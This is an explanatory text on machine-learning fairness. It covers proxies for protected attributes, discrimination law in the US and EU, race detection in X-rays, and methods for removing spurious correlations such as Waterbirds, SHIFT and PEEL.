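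Unequal error is easier to measure, and one could reject a feature if using it makes a model wrong more often about one group. But there are several kinds of error, and a model usually can't equalise them all. Suppose a test for reoffending flags 80% of the people who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't, in two groups of 100. If 50 people in the first group will reoffend, the test flags 40 of them and 10 others, so a flag is right 80% of the time. If 20 people in the second group will reoffend, it flags 16 of them and 16 others, so a flag is right only half the time. The two groups have the same error rates, but a flagged person in the second has much more reason to complain. Zhang and colleagues add that a useless model that gives everybody the same answer also has equal error rates.

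Developers could also ask the public. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit a crime. Participants judged whether it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information in bail decisions. Most thought it was unfair to use five of them.

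The researchers proposed eight properties that might explain these judgements:

| What the property concerns | Properties |
|---|---|
| Quality of the evidence | Reliability, relevance |
| The person | Privacy, whether the person chose it |
| Causes and effects | Whether it causes crime, whether using it creates a vicious cycle |
| Discrimination | Whether using it produces unequal outcomes, whether membership of a sensitive group causes it |

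In a pilot survey, people gave relevance as a reason in 74% of answers. The researchers could predict with more than 85% accuracy whether a person would call a feature fair, using that person's ratings of the eight properties. The two properties about discrimination didn't contribute significantly to the predictions. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of such surveys, reports that other studies also found people most accepting of features directly related to the decision.

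Participants often disagreed about whether a feature was fair to use, mostly because they disagreed about its properties, especially causal ones. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues hope that better data could settle some of these disagreements. That seems plausible when the dispute is about whether a feature causes crime, but less so when it is about whether the feature is private. The survey is also better evidence of what people will accept than of what is fair. Public opinion is a weak basis for protecting minorities, since a majority may see nothing wrong with a feature that harms only other people.

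These reasons conflict, and there is no formula for ranking them. Harm comes closest to covering them all, because assessing it means asking who loses from a feature, how much, and whether they have already lost from the same cause. But every selection harms the people it rejects, so deciding which harm is wrongful still depends on relevance, choice, history or error.

### Can race be separated from its effects?

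Causal diagrams of discrimination usually show race or sex as a separate node with arrows to education, income and so on. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann question this in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it means socially to be a woman or a man. If expectations about which subjects suit women are part of that category, a diagram can't separate sex from its influence on department choice. It would then make little sense to ask what would happen if we changed someone's sex and nothing else. Hu has raised similar doubts about race.

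If this is right, the idea of a resolving variable has a problem, because calling department choice resolving assumes that we can first identify sex and then follow its influence along separate paths. Kilbertus and colleagues partly avoid this problem by intervening on proxies. Researchers can change the name on a job application without imagining a change in the applicant's race. But they still need to know that the name is a proxy for race, and changing it captures only a small part of what race involves.

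Weerts and colleagues report that defenders of causal analysis reply that the method makes auditors state exactly what they think caused the unfavourable treatment. For example, an auditor can include the expectations placed on girls as a separate cause. This makes causal diagrams useful for organising an argument, even if no single point in them represents everything people mean by race or sex. Courts still largely compare each claimant with an imaginary person who differs only in the protected attribute.

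### How the law draws the line

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and includes deliberately using a stand-in for that attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group. An employer or lender can defend such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, but the defence fails if a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need.

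Fagan cites an example from the official commentary on federal lending rules, in which a lender requires a minimum income for an overdraft. The requirement may exclude women and minority applicants more often, but it would probably be lawful if income is demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit. Fagan proposes comparing models by how strongly their features act as proxies for protected attributes. If two models predict repayment equally well and only one uses postcodes, the bank should use the one without them. The choice is harder when the fairer model is slightly less accurate, and Fagan suggests lawmakers could cap the use of proxies.

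European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination covers more than disparate treatment does. It doesn't require intent, and it can include using a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues give the example of pregnancy, which the EU's court treats as inseparable from sex. In a British case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. This was direct discrimination against men aged 60 to 64, even though the pool's rule didn't mention sex.

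The classification matters because an organisation can justify indirect discrimination if its rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but it generally can't justify direct discrimination. In the admissions model, the ranking $X-A$ removes unresolved discrimination as Kilbertus and colleagues define it. But it does so by taking a point from every man because he is a man, which could itself be unlawful direct discrimination or disparate treatment.

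Sargeant and Magnusson examine a Finnish case in which a tribunal assessed a credit-scoring system feature by feature. A bank had refused a man credit for online purchases. Its system used statistics about groups of people, and the bank did not ask about his income or finances.

| Feature | The tribunal's view |
|---|---|
| Sex | Unlawful, although the man would have received credit if he had been a woman |
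| First language | Unjustified, because it separated people along ethnic lines |
| Place of residence | Unjustified without evidence that it showed whether this person could repay |
| Age | Unjustified here, but possibly acceptable for young people with little credit history |
| Income, debts and employment | Relevant, but the bank hadn't used them |

The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but it objected to judging an individual only by how other people with similar characteristics had behaved. Taken literally, that objection would rule out much of machine learning, since every model generalises from other people's records. The tribunal's examples suggest a narrower reading, in which a lender may generalise from people with similar debts but not from people who speak the same language.

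### American and European law since 2025

The US government has recently retreated from enforcing disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such enforcement low priority and to review the rules that support it (Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*). In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules. The following month, the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

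Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so workers can still sue on that basis without the government's help. A model that rejects many more women than men can still be unlawful even if no federal agency is likely to investigate it. But a rejected applicant will find it harder to discover what the model did without an agency to demand the records.

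The Supreme Court has also restricted the deliberate use of race to help disadvantaged groups. Its 2023 decision in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* ended race-based university admissions as they then existed, but universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. As Fagan points out, a university may lawfully consider family income, which correlates with race, but the Court warned that universities may not do indirectly what they can't do directly. The same feature could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on why the university chose it.

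In the EU, the directives on equal treatment continue to prohibit direct and indirect discrimination. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring. Developers of high-risk systems must check training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as those used in hiring and credit scoring.

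### Measuring how much a feature reveals

Weerts and colleagues distinguish a feature's proxy capacity (how well it reveals a protected attribute) from its proxy use (how far the model relies on that information to make predictions). For example, a photograph of a face usually reveals skin colour, but a model that uses the photograph to unlock a phone need not treat people differently because of their skin colour.

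*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, November 2026) presents a test for proxy capacity. Averages can miss a feature that reveals group membership for only a few people, so the test looks for the range of the feature's values where group members are most concentrated. In one simulation, group members made up 20% of all records but 86% of those in the most revealing range, even though the ordinary correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.02.

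The test counts the feature as a proxy if the group's share in that range reaches a threshold

$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of all records and $B$ is the strength of evidence required. This lets a lender apply the same standard to large and small groups. With $B=19$, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the records and 37% for one that makes up 3%.

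Someone still has to choose $B$, and the choice can change the result. Sharma tested California census data with $B=3$, and level of schooling counted as a proxy for people whose race was recorded as "some other race". This group made up 11.7% of the records but at least 29% of the records for people without a high-school diploma, just above the 28% threshold. With $B=19$, the threshold would have been 72%, and schooling would have passed.

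Sharma suggests setting $B$ partly from features that experts have already accepted. Credit scores, for example, differ between racial groups, but lenders generally don't regard them as forbidden proxies. Using accepted features this way makes decisions more consistent, but it also builds earlier judgements about acceptability into the test. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. Sharma acknowledges that the paper reflects a lender's point of view.

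The test also examines one feature at a time. Weerts and colleagues give an example of two features that reveal far more about sex together than separately. Suppose a boys' school began admitting girls 20 years ago. Having attended the school doesn't show that someone is a man, and neither does being over 50, but a former pupil over 50 must be one. A network that uses thousands of features can find many such combinations.

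### Race in medical images

Medical images are an extreme case, because nobody knows which features to test. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Radiologists can't identify race from X-rays, but the networks did so with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays from outside the training data.

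The researchers looked for an ordinary explanation and didn't find one. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diseases predicted it with an AUC of 0.61. The networks could still recognise race in images filtered so heavily that people couldn't tell they were X-rays. The information was spread across different parts of the body and levels of detail, so there was nothing obvious to crop out or blur.

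This shows that the images have proxy capacity, but not that diagnostic networks use it. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do, mainly with six collections of chest X-rays from different parts of the world. They found that networks trained to detect disease did rely on demographic shortcuts, and that networks encoding more demographic information tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. If a network misses disease more often in Black women than in white men, for example, more Black women will wait too long for treatment.

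Yang and colleagues then trained networks with methods that discourage such shortcuts. This largely closed the gaps between groups for new patients from the same source as the training data, while keeping overall accuracy high. At other hospitals, the improvement often disappeared, and the network that was fairest on patients from the original source was not reliably the fairest. Networks that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at these hospitals.

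That result gives developers a practical reason to discourage networks from encoding race, even where it slightly improves predictions on familiar data. It is less clear what they should do about age, which Yang and colleagues also studied. Many diseases become more common with age, so a doctor who ignored a patient's age would often make worse diagnoses. In either case, a hospital can't rely on the developer's fairness figures. It has to compare error rates among its own patients, which requires recording their age, sex and race.

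## Where does the judgement enter when a model is corrected?

Yang and colleagues could discourage their networks from using race because they had already judged its use undesirable and had each patient's race on record. Every method of removing an unwanted correlation requires a decision about what to remove. Someone has to add information to make that decision because, as Alavi (2026) notes in *Peel, Don't Whack*, the training data alone can't settle it. Two causal models can fit the same data but imply that different features will stay reliable.

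### Birds on the wrong background

One way to add it is to label the training examples by group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to test this. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. A network has to say whether each bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. The training set contains 4,795 pictures:

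| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

A rule that used only the background would classify the bird correctly in 95% of the training images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy when the researchers weighted the four combinations of bird and background by their share of the training set, but only 60.0% on its worst combination.

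Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with the loss in whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_g}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. This isn't enough for a network that can memorise its training set. Once the loss is near zero on every training picture, no group has a high loss left to reduce. The method worked well only when the researchers also kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by stopping the training early.

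Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a correction that takes less computation. They suspected that ordinary networks learn to recognise the bird as well as the background, but give the background too much weight. To check, they tested one on birds against plain grey, and its accuracy in the worst group rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. They then retrained only the last layer, which weights the features, on a small set of images with equal numbers from all four groups.

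Both teams also used CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, negation words are unusually common in contradictions. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Sagawa and colleagues) | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |
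| Ordinary (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

Retraining the last layer helps only if the network has already learned the wanted features. In one of Alavi's experiments, a network trained from scratch had barely learned to tell cats from dogs because four planted shortcuts were easier to learn. Retraining its last layer raised worst-group accuracy to only 19%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

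In both methods, the judgement enters when someone decides how to divide the examples. Sagawa and colleagues grouped the pictures by bird and background. If they had grouped them by bird and bill shape, the same algorithm would have discouraged the network from using bills. The groups also don't show which of the two attributes is unwanted. Kirichenko and colleagues also ran the task in reverse, with the background as the answer and the bird as the distraction, and got similar results.

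The division into groups can be somewhat inaccurate and still help. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling. Accuracy in the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same settings.

### Is a bird's habitat irrelevant?

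Birdwatchers routinely use habitat to identify birds, although the premise of the Waterbirds dataset is that a classifier shouldn't use the background. A dark shape far out at sea is much more likely to be a cormorant than a crow. Suppose a blurred bird looks equally like a waterbird and a landbird, and the two are equally common. If 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear over water, a water background raises the probability that the bird is a waterbird from 50% to 95%, so ignoring the background would discard good evidence.

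For this reason, the new last layer lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, with the groups weighted as in training. Whether to accept that loss depends on the use, as with the cows on grass. A biologist studying whether seabirds are moving inland should accept it, because the ordinary network would tend to miss the birds the study is about. The dataset's builders made the backgrounds misleading half the time at test, a choice that favours the biologist's use without justifying it by any facts about birds.

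### Deciding which differences don't matter

Developers can also express their judgement by choosing which changes to an input should not affect the answer. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images and keeps their labels. A developer who adds rotated photographs of cats assumes that an upside-down cat is still a cat. The same rotation would be a mistake for handwritten digits, because it turns a 6 into a 9. In adversarial training, developers make a similar assumption about every change in the permitted set $\Delta(x)$, so human preferences enter the theory of non-robust features through the choice of that set. A developer who sets the limit at 8 brightness steps assumes that no difference of 8 steps or less can matter to the label. That is safe for dogs and cats, but nobody has shown that it is safe for faint signs of disease on a tissue slide.

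Acting on these assertions can also lower accuracy. Training on repainted photographs made networks rely on shape instead of texture, but it also reduced a standard network's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 60.3%, according to Kirichenko and colleagues.

Newer methods generate the changes automatically, which makes it easier to see where the judgement enters. Alavi's procedure, PEEL, generates edits to the training images, measures how strongly each edit changes the model's output, and retrains the model to ignore the edits that pass a check. In one test, the images showed birds on misleading backgrounds, some with a misleading watermark. The possible edits included changing the background, adding or removing the watermark, and swapping in a bird of the other class without changing the label.

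The model reacted strongly to all three, so its reactions gave no reason to treat the bird differently from the watermark. A separate audit rejected all 50 of the bird replacements it examined, because replacing the bird had made the label wrong. With the audit, worst-group accuracy was 98.2%. Without it, PEEL also trained the model to ignore the bird, and worst-group accuracy fell to 85.6%.

A simplified version of Alavi's analysis shows how many mistakes such a check can make. Suppose a bird's shape indicates the right class 95% of the time, and a shortcut that nobody has corrected does so 80% of the time. If a share $\delta$ of the accepted edits wrongly replace the bird, shape will agree with the label in only

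$$0.95(1-\delta)+0.05\,\delta=0.95-0.9\,\delta$$

of the training examples. Once $\delta$ passes one in six, this drops below 80%, and the model will follow the shortcut whenever the two disagree. If the edits cover every shortcut, the check can be wrong up to half the time. Deep networks were less forgiving when the classes were unequal in size. With only the background corrected, 5% of bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

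### Switching off features inside a classifier

Group labels and edits both require someone to name the unwanted feature or find examples that lack it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) wanted a method for cases where neither is possible. They trained a classifier on short professional biographies of only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession matched perfectly, so the training data gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

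Their method, SHIFT, looks inside the classifier. Individual neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers first trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a layer's activity $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h=\sum_i a_i v_i+b+\epsilon.$$

Each direction $v_i$ is a feature, $a_i$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. SHIFT then has four steps:

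1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's predictions, by approximating how its score would change if that feature's activity were set to zero. This left 67 features that mattered.
2. Have a person inspect each one, by looking at the passages that activate it most and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote female-associated language.
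3. Set those 55 to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier a little more on the original data with those features still off.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
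| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, even though the training labels didn't show which signal was wanted. The person in step 2 supplied that information. Someone who wanted to classify biographies by gender could have inspected the same 67 features and switched off the ones about professors and nurses instead.

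The test also made that person's task easier. Marks and colleagues chose a dataset in which they already knew gender was the unwanted signal, and a feature for feminine language is easy to recognise. They describe SHIFT as able to remove signals nobody knows about in advance, but someone who did not suspect gender bias might have been less decisive. Two years later, the automatic part of the process had advanced further than the human part. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes software that finds and explains a model's behaviours without constant supervision, but a human still does the trimming in SHIFT by hand.

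### Features that resist a verdict

Setting a feature to zero removes everything it carries. A feature that responds to mentions of a women's health clinic, for example, would be evidence that someone is a nurse, and perhaps also that she is a woman. The person in step 2 can only keep both kinds of evidence or lose both. In the table, removing the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender gave a lower worst-group score than removing the 55 the researchers had picked by reading, possibly because some features in the first set also helped to identify the profession.

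Image classifiers have a similar problem. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) tested ways of correcting a classifier's internal activity after a misleading cue is gone from the picture. The corrections were more complete for backgrounds than for objects placed beside a car, because the objects interact more with the features of the car and its surroundings.

Other features have no clear description. Marks and colleagues tried SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them and so couldn't tell which to switch off. Even with sparse autoencoders, the leftover term $\epsilon$, which nobody can interpret, accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in activity.

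SHIFT leaves alone the parts of a model that a person can't explain, which in effect treats them as legitimate. This could be a mistake for the pneumonia detector, because traces of the hospital were spread over most of the image and might never form a feature anyone could name. But removing everything a person can't explain would also remove discoveries such as the sex differences in the retina.

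### Removing a feature can hurt some groups

Removing a feature can make a model worse even when everyone agrees that the feature is spurious. Khani and Liang (2020) showed this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, using a linear model in which the wanted features completely determine the answer, so the spurious feature adds no information.

Let the correct answer be $y=2z_1+2z_2+2z_3$, and let the spurious feature be $s=z_1+2z_2-2z_3$. The only training example has $z=(1,0,0)$, so $s=1$ and $y=2$. Many sets of weights fit it, and the training method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without $s$, that means a weight of 2 on $z_1$. With $s$, it is cheaper to put a weight of 1 on each of $z_1$ and $s$, since $1^2+1^2$ is less than $2^2$. Substituting for $s$ gives the two models' predictions:

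$$\hat y_{\text{without}}=2z_1,\qquad \hat y_{\text{with}}=z_1+s=2z_1+2z_2-2z_3.$$

The training example contains no information about $z_2$ or $z_3$. The model without $s$ ignores both, while the model with $s$ makes a guess about them that happens to be right for $z_2$ and wrong for $z_3$.

| New case | Correct answer | Without $s$ | With $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z=(1,1,0)$ | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| $z=(1,0,1)$ | 4 | 2 | 0 |

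Removing $s$ therefore hurts people who differ in $z_2$ and helps people who differ in $z_3$. Khani and Liang proved that balancing the data, so that $s$ and $y$ are unrelated, doesn't guarantee that removal will help. The effect comes from having too few examples to determine the weights, and in their experiments it shrank as they added training data.

They found the same unevenness in a small neural network that used CelebA photographs to predict whether someone was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature.

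| People wearing | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The average fell by one point, while individual groups lost up to 11 points or gained up to 26. In a toxicity detector, removing identity words raised accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" by 19 points but lowered it on toxic ones by 40. Part of that loss may come from biased labels. For instance, annotators had marked a comment saying that a user "is gay" as toxic, so a detector that correctly classified it as harmless would be scored as wrong. But some of the loss is presumably abuse that the detector now misses, often aimed at the people the correction was meant to help.

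### Suppressing one shortcut and exposing another

Corrections can also shift a model's errors from one shortcut to another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network has to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also has a background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and each of these matches the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a network lost when the background, the object or both were misleading.

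| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Worst-group, both cues labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Worst-group, only background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Worst-group, only object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

Labelling only the background made the network much worse at handling a misleading object, and vice versa. Alavi explains this by treating cues as votes. Suppose the car's shape has 1 vote and the background and object have 2 each. If only the object misleads, the correct answer wins by $1+2-2=1$. Without the background's votes, it loses by 1, although the object has no more influence than before. If both cues mislead, removing the background's votes improves the margin from $-3$ to $-1$. This fits the last column, where labelling even one cue reduced the loss.

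Khani and Liang found another mechanism, in which the second shortcut does gain influence. In one of their linear examples, removing one spurious feature raised the weight on another from $2/3$ to 1, because the model still had to fit the same training data.

A developer can only label the shortcuts someone has noticed. ImageNet had been in use for over a decade when Li, Evtimov and colleagues discovered that many of its pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding the watermark to images made every model they tested more likely to predict "carton". Training the last layer on repainted images, to reduce reliance on texture, slightly increased reliance on the watermark.

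### Methods that claim to need no labels

Some methods are meant to find the unwanted feature without group labels. A common design trains one network briefly, treats its mistakes as examples where the shortcut fails, and gives those examples extra weight when training a second network. This design replaces the labels with the assumption that whatever a network learns first should be suppressed.

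This matters a lot on UrbanCars, where Li, Evtimov and colleagues tried one such method, Just Train Twice, with the first network trained for either one or two passes through the data.

| Training of first network | Loss with misleading background | Loss with misleading object |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 8.1 points | 13.3 points |
| Two passes | 23.3 points | 5.3 points |

After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time, so its mistakes mostly revealed the background. A second pass brought both figures to about 71% and led the method to treat the object as the defect and correct for it instead.

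Other methods, such as the one in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021), treat features as likely shortcuts if they are simple or predict suspiciously well. That paper's experiments used shortcuts the researchers had planted, such as a red or blue line three pixels long in the corner of an image, so the suspicion was correct by design. But legitimate features can be simple too. A broken bone may be the most obvious thing in an X-ray, and a method that penalized the network for learning it quickly would push the network towards less reliable features.

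Human judgement often re-enters when researchers choose a method's settings. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all methods in this field use group labels for tuning, even those that train without them. The number of passes in Just Train Twice is one such setting. The human contribution is easier to see in DivDis, which shows a person the rival rules, and in inoculation prompting, in which someone describes the flaw in the training prompt.

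The most recent approach is to leave the judgement to another AI model. A version of PEEL compares the pictures a classifier gets wrong with those it gets confidently right, and a language model turns the differences into guesses about what caused the errors. The language model also discards any guess about the object being classified, so it decides what counts as the object and what counts as its surroundings. This worked well on Waterbirds when the system could choose from exact, ready-made edits (93.5% worst-group accuracy), but less well when it had to generate its own (80.0%).

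The system failed on CelebA, where the unwanted cue for hair colour is a person's sex. It identified the cue correctly, but the AI models that audited the edits rejected the edit that changed a person's apparent sex in all three runs. In one run they kept an edit about beards, and in the other two they rejected every edit. The classifiers ended up no better than ordinary ones.
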